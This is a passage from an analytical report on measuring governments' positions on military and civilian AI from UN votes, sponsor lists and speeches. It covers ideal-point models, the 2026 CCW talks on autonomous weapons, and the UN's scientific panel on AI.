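Lopsided votes also inflate agreement scores. In a 167–5–5 vote, two states picked at random have an 89% chance of having voted the same way. A high score between two governments may therefore mean only that both usually vote with the majority.

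### Deriving the ideal-point model

*Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten, 2017) proposed a model to deal with these problems. The model estimates each state's position in each year from 1946 to 2012 on a single line that reflects attitudes to the US-led international order.

The logic starts with distance. Suppose state i is at position θ on the line in a given year. A resolution would move policy to point y, and rejecting it would leave policy at point s. If the state's dislike of an outcome grows with the square of its distance, its gain from passing the resolution is

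(θ − s)² − (θ − y)² = 2(y − s)θ + (s² − y²)

The θ² terms cancel, leaving a straight line in θ. Its slope, 2(y − s), is the resolution's discrimination parameter, β. A large β means that the vote separates states at opposite ends sharply, and a β of zero means that position has no effect on how anyone votes. The last term is the same for every state, so it can become part of the thresholds for voting. Adding a random amount ε for everything else that might affect a delegation gives

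support = βθ + ε

The state votes no if its support is below a first cutpoint, c₁, abstains if it is between c₁ and a second cutpoint, c₂, and votes yes if it is above c₂. Each resolution has its own β and its own cutpoints. If ε follows a standard normal distribution, whose cumulative probability is written Φ, then

P(no) = Φ(c₁ − βθ)

P(abstain) = Φ(c₂ − βθ) − Φ(c₁ − βθ)

P(yes) = 1 − Φ(c₂ − βθ)

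On a hypothetical resolution with β = 1, c₁ = −1 and c₂ = 0, a state at θ = +1 has an 84% probability of voting yes, 14% of abstaining and 2% of voting no. For a state at θ = −1, the probabilities are 16%, 34% and 50%. The first state is about five times as likely to vote yes as the second, so a yes vote is good evidence about where a state stands.

If the cutpoints are lowered to −3 and −2.5, as might happen with a text that almost every state can accept, the state at +1 is nearly certain to vote yes, and the state at −1 does so 93% of the time. A yes is then only 1.07 times as likely from the state at +1, so it provides almost no evidence.

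Researchers observe only the votes, so software searches for the positions, slopes and cutpoints that best fit all the votes. As with Wordfish, the analyst has to fix the centre, spread and direction of the scale. Separate cutpoints are an advantage over agreement scores because they let the model estimate from the votes whether abstaining on a given text was closer to a yes or a no.

### Linking one year to the next

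If a state votes yes less often this year than last, it may have changed its mind, or the resolutions may have become more demanding. The votes from one year alone can't show which explanation is right.

Bailey and colleagues make years comparable by using resolutions that the UN General Assembly passes repeatedly, with little change, as bridges between years. If an analyst gives a repeated resolution the same β and cutpoints in both years, and a state changes its vote on it, the state's ideal point has probably moved.

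The military AI resolutions are poor bridge votes for comparing states' positions across years because their texts changed. The 2025 version of the general military AI resolution added the Geneva exchanges. The 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons mandated talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). The 2025 version instead asked the parties to a convention on conventional weapons to finish the elements of a possible instrument in their Geneva arms talks. Those talks ended in November 2026 with agreement on more talks, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). If a model treats the versions as identical, it will attribute every changed vote to a change in a state's position, even when the state was responding to the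 new wording.

A dynamic model also links the positions themselves, usually by assuming that this year's θ is last year's plus a random change:

θ(this year) = θ(last year) + change, where the change has mean 0 and variance σ²

This steadies the estimates but can hide a real break. Imagine that a state was at +2 last year, that σ² is 0.1, and that this year's votes alone would put it at −1 with a variance of 0.2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives

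(2/0.1 − 1/0.2) / (1/0.1 + 1/0.2) = 1

The estimate moves only a third of the way to −1. With enough votes to reduce the second variance to 0.02, it would move to −0.5. A sudden change like the American one in 2025 would therefore show up much more clearly in a scale based on all UN votes than in one based on a few votes about AI.

### How little a lopsided vote reveals

Entropy, a measure from information theory, gives a rough idea of how much a vote can reveal. It is the average surprise, in bits, from learning how a randomly chosen state voted:

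H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of states voting yes, voting no or abstaining, and the formula adds one term for each of the three options. If all states vote yes, the votes are fully predictable and H is zero. If they split evenly three ways, H reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

In the 167–5–5 vote on military AI, 94.4% of the votes were yes, 2.8% were no and 2.8% were abstentions. The yes votes contribute 0.08 bits of entropy and the other two groups 0.145 each, for a total of about 0.37 bits. The 118–9–44 vote on nuclear command has an entropy of about 1.10 bits.

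| Plenary vote | Result | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 152–4–11 | 0.51 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | 0.53 |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | 0.45 |
| Military AI, 2024 | 159–2–5 | 0.29 |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | 0.37 |
| Nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | 1.10 |

The six votes add up to 3.2 bits of information out of a possible 9.5, and the single vote on nuclear command accounts for a third of the 3.2 bits. These figures are upper limits on how much the votes can reveal about governments' positions, because some of the variation comes from instructions that arrived late or from reasons unrelated to AI.

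The average also hides a large difference between states. Learning that a state voted no on the 2025 military AI text provides about 5 bits of information, while learning that it voted yes provides 0.08. The vote is quite informative about the ten states that did not support the text, but barely distinguishes the other 167 from one another.

### Why these votes can't support an AI scale

A scale specific to AI would have to use fewer than a dozen votes, even counting the few on civilian AI. In the 2025 plenary vote on autonomous weapons, thirteen states opposed the resolution or abstained, and they included all ten states that did not support that year's military AI resolution. Every other state that took part in both votes supported both resolutions. Only the nuclear vote separates these states, which number well over 150, so the three 2025 votes can sort them into three groups at most.

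One of those groups consists only of Britain, France and the Central African Republic, which voted yes on the first two texts and no on the nuclear one. A scale built from these votes could not show whether Brazil is more worried about military AI than Kenya, although their governments may well differ.

The model also has trouble placing states that always vote yes. If a higher θ makes a yes more likely on every resolution, the best-fitting θ for such a state is infinite. Wordfish has the same problem with a delegate who uses none of its words. An analyst can prevent this by assuming that positions follow a normal distribution, but that assumption then determines the estimated positions of most states.

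Bailey's *Data* page lists a 2001 paper on estimating ideal points from few votes with random effects, which treat states' positions as draws from a common distribution. The estimates are more stable because they use information from other states, but the method can't distinguish between governments that cast identical votes and share the same background characteristics.

The committee held 27 paragraph votes on the three drafts in 2025. These votes help separate the few critics from each other, as the American and Russian scores show, but for most states they only add more yes votes. The model also assumes that votes are independent, and paragraph votes are far from independent. Belarus, for example, announced that it would abstain on the military AI resolution and on every paragraph put to a vote. A dataset would record that single decision 15 times, so the software would greatly overstate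 the certainty of its estimate for Belarus.

The nuclear vote would dominate any scale estimated from these votes, and it may not be mainly about AI. The text demands human control over nuclear command systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", a phrase that touches on a long-running dispute about disarmament. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no. Britain, France and the United States had stated in 2022 that humans should stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their no votes are weak evidence that they want machines to make those decisions.

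### What a general scale can add

A scale based on all UN votes can provide a baseline, though it doesn't measure views on AI. The First Committee alone held recorded votes on 49 drafts in 2025, so each state's general position is fairly well known. A researcher can use that position to predict how a state will vote on AI, then look for votes that differ from the prediction.

Poland usually votes with its European Union partners, so a general scale would predict a yes on autonomous weapons, but it abstained in 2025. So did Türkiye. Both countries had sponsored the military AI resolution, so their objection is probably to something about autonomous weapons, or about this text, and not to UN discussion of military AI. In the committee, Japan, South Korea, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania joined them in abstaining on one paragraph of the autonomous weapons draft. Most of these countries are near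 Russia or North Korea, which suggests that worries about defence affected their votes. A scale of attitudes to the American-led order would be unlikely to capture that.

China and Russia often vote together, but in 2025 China supported all 13 military AI paragraphs in the comparison above, while Russia supported none.

Bailey and colleagues report that the general scale is also better than simple agreement at separating real shifts in foreign policy from noise, and less sensitive to changes in the UN's agenda. They show that the choice of measure affects conclusions about the democratic peace, the claim that democracies rarely fight one another.

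American votes in 2025 could make the scale harder to interpret, though. If the line measures attitudes to an order that the United States leads, its meaning is unclear once the United States opposes most of what the Assembly adopts. When the United States and Russia both vote no, the model may place them closer together on the line or lower the β of those resolutions. In either case, an analyst who compares AI votes with the scale should leave the AI votes out when estimating it, because otherwise part of the match will be circular.

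### Whether one dimension is enough

Political scientists have long disagreed about how many dimensions UN voting has. Soo Yeon Kim and Bruce Russett argued in 1996 that a division between rich and poor countries had replaced the one between East and West, and that separate groups of issues still divided states in different ways. Erik Voeten found in 2000 that a single dimension accounted for most voting after the Cold War, with states in much the same order as before. Adding a dimension always improves the fit, so the dispute is about whether the improvement justifies a model that is harder to interpret.

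A one-dimensional model can't fit the military AI votes of 2025 without treating at least one of them as a random departure. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia voted no, China abstained and Britain voted yes, which puts China between Britain and the other two. On nuclear command, the United States, Russia and Britain all voted no. The model would predict a no vote from any state between them, but China didn't vote no.

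With two dimensions, support becomes

support = β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + ε

The first dimension might represent willingness to accept UN discussion of military technology, and the second support for nuclear deterrence. Britain could then be high on both, and the United States low on the first but high on the second. This is plausible, but three votes can't confirm it, because two dimensions can fit almost any three votes. Evidence would have to come from votes on the many other resolutions on nuclear weapons.

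The model can also mislead when states reject a text for opposite reasons. Mexico and the United States both abstained on a paragraph of the military AI draft that, according to Russia, promotes the idea of "responsible use". Yet Mexico was a main sponsor of the autonomous weapons resolution that the United States opposed. One government may find such language too weak and another too intrusive. Because the model assumes that support rises steadily from one end of the scale to the other, it would treat the two abstentions as evidence that the governments hold similar positions. Adding a second dimension can help if other votes separate them, but reading their explanations of vote is usually a quicker way to learn why they abstained.

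### Aid and pressure

Votes may also reflect what a government needs from others. Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele studied 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and found strong evidence that American aid had bought votes in the Assembly, mainly through grants and general budget support. They found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors. The US government has reported to Congress since the 1980s on how often each country votes with it, so delegations know that their votes are tracked.

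Pressure doesn't always produce the vote the stronger state wants. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a resolution against American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 to 9, but 35 states abstained and 21 did not vote. Some of them may have abstained or stayed away because it was an easy way to avoid offending either side.

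There is little sign that American pressure changed the 2025 vote on military AI. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting no, and many recipients of American aid voted yes. Sixteen states did not vote. Pressure might explain a few of those absences, but small missions also miss votes because they are short of staff. The United States may not have pressed anyone very hard, since a few more votes against the text could not have defeated it.

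This objection matters less for predicting the next UN vote than for identifying which governments are worried about military AI. Someone predicting votes can leave the effects of aid in the score, because the same pressures will probably be there next time. For someone trying to identify worried governments, a poor state's score might partly measure its dependence on a donor. Changes in the state's votes are still informative if the donor's influence is fairly constant, but this assumption fails when the donor reverses its own position, as the United States did.

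Of the six plenary votes, only the one on nuclear command divided states enough to test for such effects. A researcher could check whether recipients of American, British or French aid were more likely to abstain than similar states that received none. The comparison would have to account for military alliances, because a state under another country's nuclear protection has reasons to abstain that are unrelated to aid.

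## Autonomous weapons as a test of whether words and votes predict a treaty

Governments have held talks on autonomous weapons since 2014, and researchers can now compare their speeches and votes with a result. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Just over three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted in the First Committee for moving to negotiations.

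### From 13,773 speeches to two dimensions

*Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security* (Finke and Risse, 2025) provides the most detailed measurement of how states talk about disarmament. It analyses all 13,773 speeches that member states gave in the First Committee from 1993 to 2019. The committee debates subjects ranging from landmines to nuclear warheads and satellites. A single Wordfish scale can't represent a government that is strict about one subject and relaxed about another, so Finke and Risse combined three methods.

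They began with a structural topic model, which sorted the vocabulary into eight topics. Two were procedural, and the other six were nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, landmines and similar weapons, the arms trade, regional conflicts, and space and cyberspace. The model also gives each word an exclusivity score for each topic, the probability that a speaker who uses the word is discussing that topic. "Plutonium" is rare but scores high for the nuclear topic, while "issue" is common in nuclear debates but scores low.

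Next they merged each state's speeches from a given year into one text, which gave 3,117 texts, and ran Wordfish 1,000 times for each topic. Each run used a random sample of words, and words exclusive to the topic were more likely to be included. A state's position on a topic is its average over the 1,000 runs, and the spread shows how uncertain that estimate is. This separates what a state says about landmines from what it says about nuclear weapons without anyone cutting the speeches into passages. Differences in estimated position can still reflect emphasis rather than disagreement. On space, Finke and Risse acknowledge that their scale measures only how much each state talked about the subject.

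The last step was principal component analysis, which looks for topics where states' positions vary together. If the states that dwell on victims when discussing landmines also do so when discussing the arms trade, one number can summarise both positions. Two such numbers accounted for about 78% of the variation. The first covers landmines, the arms trade and regional conflicts, and runs from security interests, marked by words about aggression, defence and strikes, to humanitarian ones, marked by words about violence, displacement and contamination. The second covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and new technologies, and separates defenders of the existing order from its critics.

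On conventional weapons, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Cambodia and Honduras are near the humanitarian end. Russia, China, North Korea, Brazil, the Middle East and North Africa, and Western democracies are on the security side. South Africa, Türkiye and Denmark are in between. States that buy and sell more arms tend to speak more about security. Positions also change with governments and wars. American speeches became more humanitarian under President Obama and less so under President Trump, and Ukraine's turned sharply towards security after Russia annexed Crimea.

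Finke and Risse compared these positions with a measure of support for conventional arms control based on General Assembly votes. The correlation across 181 states was 0.54, which means that speeches and votes share about 29% of their variation. The paper leaves open whether the scores can predict what states do. The autonomous weapons talks allow a rough test, although the speeches end in 2019 and are much more about guns and mines than about AI.

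### Twelve years of talks under a consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties. Its rules are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon, the most recent adopted in 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a formal expert group. In 2021 they told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments could work on a text without agreeing on whether it would bind them.

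Most delegations had already seen their preferred language removed once. *Road to nowhere* (Acheson, 2022), by a disarmament campaigner, describes how the expert group's draft that year began with many elements of a possible legal response, which a majority supported, and ended as a "hollowed out report".

Support for negotiations still grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from the group's draft. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number at over 70 a year later. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days each in 2027 and 2028.

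### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia blocked the opening session of the Review Conference on 16 November in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak as an observer (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, as saying that the whole week was informal because the conference never adopted an agenda.

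A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028 early in the week. The most detailed account of what happened next is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday and overnight, the majority retreated in stages:

- a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain
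- a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements
- at about 2 a.m., a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions"

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3.30 a.m. Under the final text, the expert group is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.

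The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties will choose between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework only after the drafting is finished. That choice also requires consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty in 2026 will have another chance to block one.

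Russia and the United States resisted on different grounds. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Russia also cited its earlier paper, which said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests. This nearly describes the dimension that Finke and Risse found. Before the conference, Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising the Guardian, named Israel as another opponent of a timetable for a binding instrument.

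The account may make the majority look more united than it was, because the decisive sessions were closed and Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more positive about the outcome, calling it a "significant achievement", the Associated Press reported. The wording of the group's task partly supports her view, since it has gone from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument". At that pace, though, a binding treaty could be many years away.

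### Six states compared

The table compares six states' speeches on conventional weapons, their votes on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, and what they did about the new mandate.

| State | Speeches, 1993–2019 | Votes | Conduct in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Security | No in 2023, 2025 and 2026 | Refused the word "negotiate" |
| United States | Security | Yes in 2023, no in 2025 and 2026 | Wanted voluntary norms and helped weaken the text |
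| Britain | Security | Yes in 2025 | Did not join a 50-state call for a negotiating mandate |
| France | Security | Yes in 2025 | Joined the call |
| Brazil | Security | Yes in 2025, as a sponsor | Joined the call and was one of the seven proposers |
| Türkiye | In between | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 | Called the experts' text a "solid basis" for further work |

The speech scores predict treaty positions poorly. Five of the six states are on the security side, but their conduct ranges from Russia's refusal to Brazil's leadership. After Finke and Risse accounted for wealth, arms trading and other differences, Europe was closer to the security end than any other region, yet three of the seven proposers were European. None of the three states named above at the humanitarian end was a proposer.

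The scores may still describe the speeches accurately. They are averages over 27 years, and a government can talk about conventional arms in terms of security while objecting to machines that choose their own targets. Scores based only on recent speeches about autonomous weapons might predict better, but nobody has published a comparable set. Until someone does, the study's main use for AI is probably to show that disarmament debates have more than one dimension.

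Recent no votes were a much better guide to which states resisted a treaty timetable. The resolution passed in October 2026 with five votes against and nine abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The five votes against came from Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, and included all three states reported to be resisting a timetable.

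Older votes would have been misleading. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as voting no in 2023. Israel abstained and the United States voted yes. An analyst working from that list would have expected opposition from India and support from the United States.

### What the yes votes left out

The United States could vote yes in 2023 and still oppose a treaty. Among other things, that resolution asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons, which a government can support without wanting new law. Even the 2026 resolution called only for negotiations on "an instrument", so a state that wanted voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

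Britain is the clearest case in the table of a government that voted yes but held back from binding rules. It supported the 2025 resolution but has argued in the past that existing international law is enough. When 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, Britain was not among them. There is no report that it blocked anything at the conference, and it had no need to, because Russia and the United States were already blocking. Under a consensus rule, a reluctant government can stay quiet and let a more determined one take the blame, so its opposition is hard to measure.

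The number of supporters falls as the commitment becomes more specific:

| What states did | Number |
|---|---|
| Voted for negotiations on an instrument, October 2026 | 163 |
| Supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument, November 2026 | 98 |
| Said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, August 2026 | Over 70 |
| Called for a strict negotiating mandate, October 2026 | 50 |
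| Proposed a treaty mandate with a one-year deadline, October 2026 | 7 |

The 98, which JURIST cites, is a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots that combines firm supporters of a binding instrument with governments that were merely open to one. At least 65 of the states that voted yes were therefore not on record as even open to one. Most of them were probably absent or silent rather than opposed, and some don't belong to the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) noted that 66 of the states ready to negotiate in August were parties to the CCW, just over half of the 128 whose consent a treaty mandate needed.

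Sponsorship predicted which states would lead the push for a treaty better than voting did. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists 31 states that put forward that year's draft, including six of the seven proposers (all but Panama). Seven states picked at random from those that voted yes would have included only one or two sponsors on average. The overlap partly reflects persistence, because the same foreign ministries ran both campaigns, but the sponsor list would still have been a good place for an analyst in 2025 to start looking for a treaty's likely leaders.

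Military interest alone did not decide which side a state took. Stop Killer Robots points out that the 42 countries Brazil spoke for included some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. France, which has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, joined the call for negotiations.

### What was predictable

Several people close to the talks predicted the outcome months ahead. In March 2026 the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the Secretary-General's deadline for agreeing a binding instrument that year would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint. In early September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that diplomats doubted the talks would succeed. They could predict this without a statistical model because they knew that the decision required consensus and that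 two military powers opposed it.

A simple calculation shows why a large majority counts for so little under this rule. If each of the 128 parties had a 99% chance of accepting a mandate, and they all decided independently, the chance that every one of them would accept is

0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28

So a proposal that almost every government likes would still fail nearly three times out of four. Real governments don't decide independently, and few small states would block a conference alone. In practice, the result depends on the handful of states willing to object alone. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the pro-treaty side gained dozens of supporters, but that could not produce a treaty mandate while Russia and the United States held out.

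The details were harder to predict. The October vote identified five opponents, but it didn't show that Russia would hold out longest and fight over a single verb, or how far the majority would retreat. Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol, and the majority could have let the conference end with nothing. They accepted the weaker text, presumably because they preferred a slow process to none. Speeches and votes measure what governments say they want, but are little help in predicting what they will accept late in a negotiation.

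The CCW is only one case, so it supports a limited lesson. Its disappointing outcomes in 2021, 2022 and 2026 involved mostly the same states under the same consensus rule, so they don't count as three independent tests. The effect of the rule also can't be separated from the power of the objectors. A majority vote would probably have started treaty negotiations, but Russia and the United States could still have refused to join the treaty.

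Governments frustrated with the CCW have negotiated weapons bans outside it before, on anti-personnel mines in the 1990s and cluster munitions in the 2000s, without the largest military powers. Rauf told Deen that whether states try this for autonomous weapons depends on the next two years of talks and on the majority's political will. In such a process, the number of committed supporters would be a good guide to whether a treaty gets written, and the no votes would be a guide to which armies it leaves out.

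## Civilian AI resolutions, from consensus in 2024 to a split vote in 2026

In Geneva, a consensus rule let two governments hold back almost everyone else. The General Assembly has no such rule, so any member can ask for a vote, and a majority of those voting yes or no decides. Members adopted three resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024 and 2025, then voted twice in 2026.

| Date | Decision | Who put it forward | Result |
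|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Resolution 78/265, on safe and trustworthy AI | United States | Consensus |
| July 2024 | Resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity | China | Consensus |
| August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | President of the Assembly | Consensus |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's 40 members | UN Secretary-General | 117–2–2 |
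| November 2026 | Draft on the panel and the Dialogue (Second Committee) | Russia | 79–57–47 |

A dataset of recorded votes would contain only the last two rows. It would leave out the texts that most governments worked on and make it look as if they have argued about civilian AI from the start.

### The American and Chinese texts of 2024

The American resolution is titled *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the resolution stressed human rights at every stage from design to use, and AI's potential to speed up progress on all 17 Sustainable Development Goals. China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, followed on 1 July. According to Asharq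 Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, it focused on equal opportunities for countries to use and benefit from AI.

Both texts use the development frame. China's gives more weight to equity, because it starts from the gap between countries that have the technology and countries that don't. The American text also aims to let every nation take advantage of AI, but it starts from the qualities that AI systems should have. Although the American title includes the words "safe" and "secure", neither resolution counts as a catastrophic-risk text under the coding rules, because neither warns of mass harm or loss of human control.

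China's text also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. A Chinese diplomat could use this phrase to object to American limits on chip exports, though most readers would take it as a general wish. Two rivals can both accept language like this because each can interpret it differently.

Coding a resolution also differs from coding a speech because a resolution has many authors. The United States needed support from developing countries, so some of the development language in its text may be there to win their support. To measure what the United States itself wanted to emphasise, a researcher would have to compare its first draft with the final version. The frames in the final text are better evidence of what the whole membership could accept.

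### What sponsor lists can recover

China was among the 123 countries that co-sponsored the American resolution, which brought the total to 124 sponsors including the United States. China's own text had more than 140 sponsors, by the Chinese government's count. The UN has 193 members, so at least 124 + 140 − 193 = 71 states must have sponsored both.

These totals therefore rule out a simple split into an American camp and a Chinese one, but anywhere from 0 to 53 states could have sponsored only the American text, and anywhere from 16 to 69 only the Chinese one. The totals also don't show how the sponsors were spread across regions. To learn both, a researcher has to compare the names on the two lists and sort them by regional group. The states that appear on only one list are the interesting ones, because their governments sponsored one text and not the other even though both passed by consensus.

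Seabra and Mesquita go further and estimate ideal points from sponsorship. The logic is close to that of the voting model, except that each state has two options (sponsor or not) instead of three. A simple version is

P(state i sponsors draft j) = Φ(α_i + β_j θ_i − c_j)

As before, θ_i is the state's position and β_j measures how sharply the draft separates the two ends of the scale. The cutpoint c_j is high for a draft that few states want to sponsor. The extra term, α_i, represents how readily a state sponsors drafts in general, which matters because some missions sponsor hundreds of drafts a year and others very few.

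For a draft with β = 1 and c = 0, a state at θ = +1 with an average tendency to sponsor (α = 0) has an 84% chance of joining, and a state at θ = −1 with the same α has a 16% chance. A small mission at θ = +1 that rarely sponsors (α = −1) has a 50% chance. Without α, the model would place that mission in the middle, even though it agrees with the first state and only has fewer staff.

Sponsor lists can contain a lot of information even when votes contain none. On the entropy measure, a consensus decision scores zero, while a list of 124 of the 193 states scores 0.94 bits out of a possible 1. But much of this may be noise, because not sponsoring a draft is weak evidence that a state opposes it. Its delegation may not have received instructions in time, or the state may not have cared.

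Joining late can also take very little effort. In United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee*, an automatic transcript of a Second Committee meeting in 2025, an official asks just before the decision whether any other countries wish to co-sponsor, and delegates press their microphone buttons. A state that spent months negotiating a text can end up on the same list as one that pressed a button at the last minute. Coding when each state joined would help to separate them.

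The same transcript shows why sponsorship by blocs is hard to count. Iraq submitted a draft on trade for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, and the chair then invited only non-members to add their names. A program could record this as one sponsor or as 134. The higher number is formally right, but few of those 134 governments made a separate decision about the text.

### A resolution with no list of sponsors

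Votes and sponsorship are of little use for measuring individual governments' positions on resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists only the President of the Assembly as the draft's submitter, although Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations. An official often submits a text that everyone has negotiated so that it doesn't appear to be any one government's proposal.

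The disagreements show up in the successive drafts. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, the third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The fourth replaced it with negotiations on a declaration of "common understandings". The final text dropped the declaration and provided only for an input to further discussions and to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. Members reached agreement on annual talks about AI governance partly by dropping the plan to negotiate a result.

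They also described the outcome differently. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, said AI's benefits depend on equitable access and on the "full inclusion of developing countries" in shaping the rules. Iraq added that the bloc's flexibility in the talks did not mean it had given up its priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence and the participation of groups other than governments. Iraq's statement uses the equity frame, while Denmark's fits none of the four frames well, apart from a remark that the new bodies would particularly benefit developing countries.

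American behaviour that day is harder to interpret. The United States demanded a vote on a routine text about UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries, and cast the only vote against it. Although it was evidently willing to oppose a text alone, it let the AI resolution pass. An analyst might reasonably have concluded that the United States could accept the panel.

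### The vote on the panel

Six months later, with the same president in office, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members. Its delegate registered a "strong objection" to the panel "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Michael Kratsios had used the same sovereignty frame in the Security Council.

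Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel's creation, and Cyprus had welcomed the panel on behalf of a group of countries that included Ukraine. But Ukraine objected to one of the 40 experts, a Russian nominee who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject only that expert. A scale built from this vote would move Ukraine towards the United States, even though the United States had an entirely different objection.

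The 117 countries that voted yes also held a range of views. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain was more interested in how the experts would write their reports and handle disagreements, and asked them to publish their procedures. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, talked about public services, education and the fair inclusion of developing countries, and regretted that there was a vote at all.

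Seventy-two states did not vote, a large number for a decision that drew so little opposition. Some may have been barred from voting under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which takes away a country's vote if it owes two full years of contributions. The same meeting took note that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit. A dataset should therefore code absences separately from abstentions.

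### Russia's draft

In November 2026 Russia brought the Second Committee a draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *В ООН одобрили российский проект резолюции по управлению ИИ* (2026), which relies on the Russian news agency TASS, reports that the draft had 13 paragraphs and covered only non-military AI. Its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea.

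The most detailed description of the draft comes from the Russian side. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) says the draft reviewed the first year of the two bodies' work and affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating discussion of AI. It also called for technology transfer, more technical capacity in developing countries, stronger "digital sovereignty", protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and an end to digital inequality. Of the four frames, the draft mostly uses development and equity, with some sovereignty. None of the published accounts mentions language about catastrophe, although Russia had warned the Security Council of an existential risk 14 months earlier.

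In 2026 the United States voted against a text containing a principle that it had introduced to the Assembly in 2024. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) quotes a line from the text requiring respect for human rights and fundamental freedoms throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of 2024 made the same point in nearly the same words.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, told the committee that other delegations had complained during the negotiations that the draft created a parallel process, quoted selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Dialogue, and focused too much on open-source technology. Russia removed what it considered the most problematic provisions and incorporated suggestions from regional groups, but that did not produce consensus.

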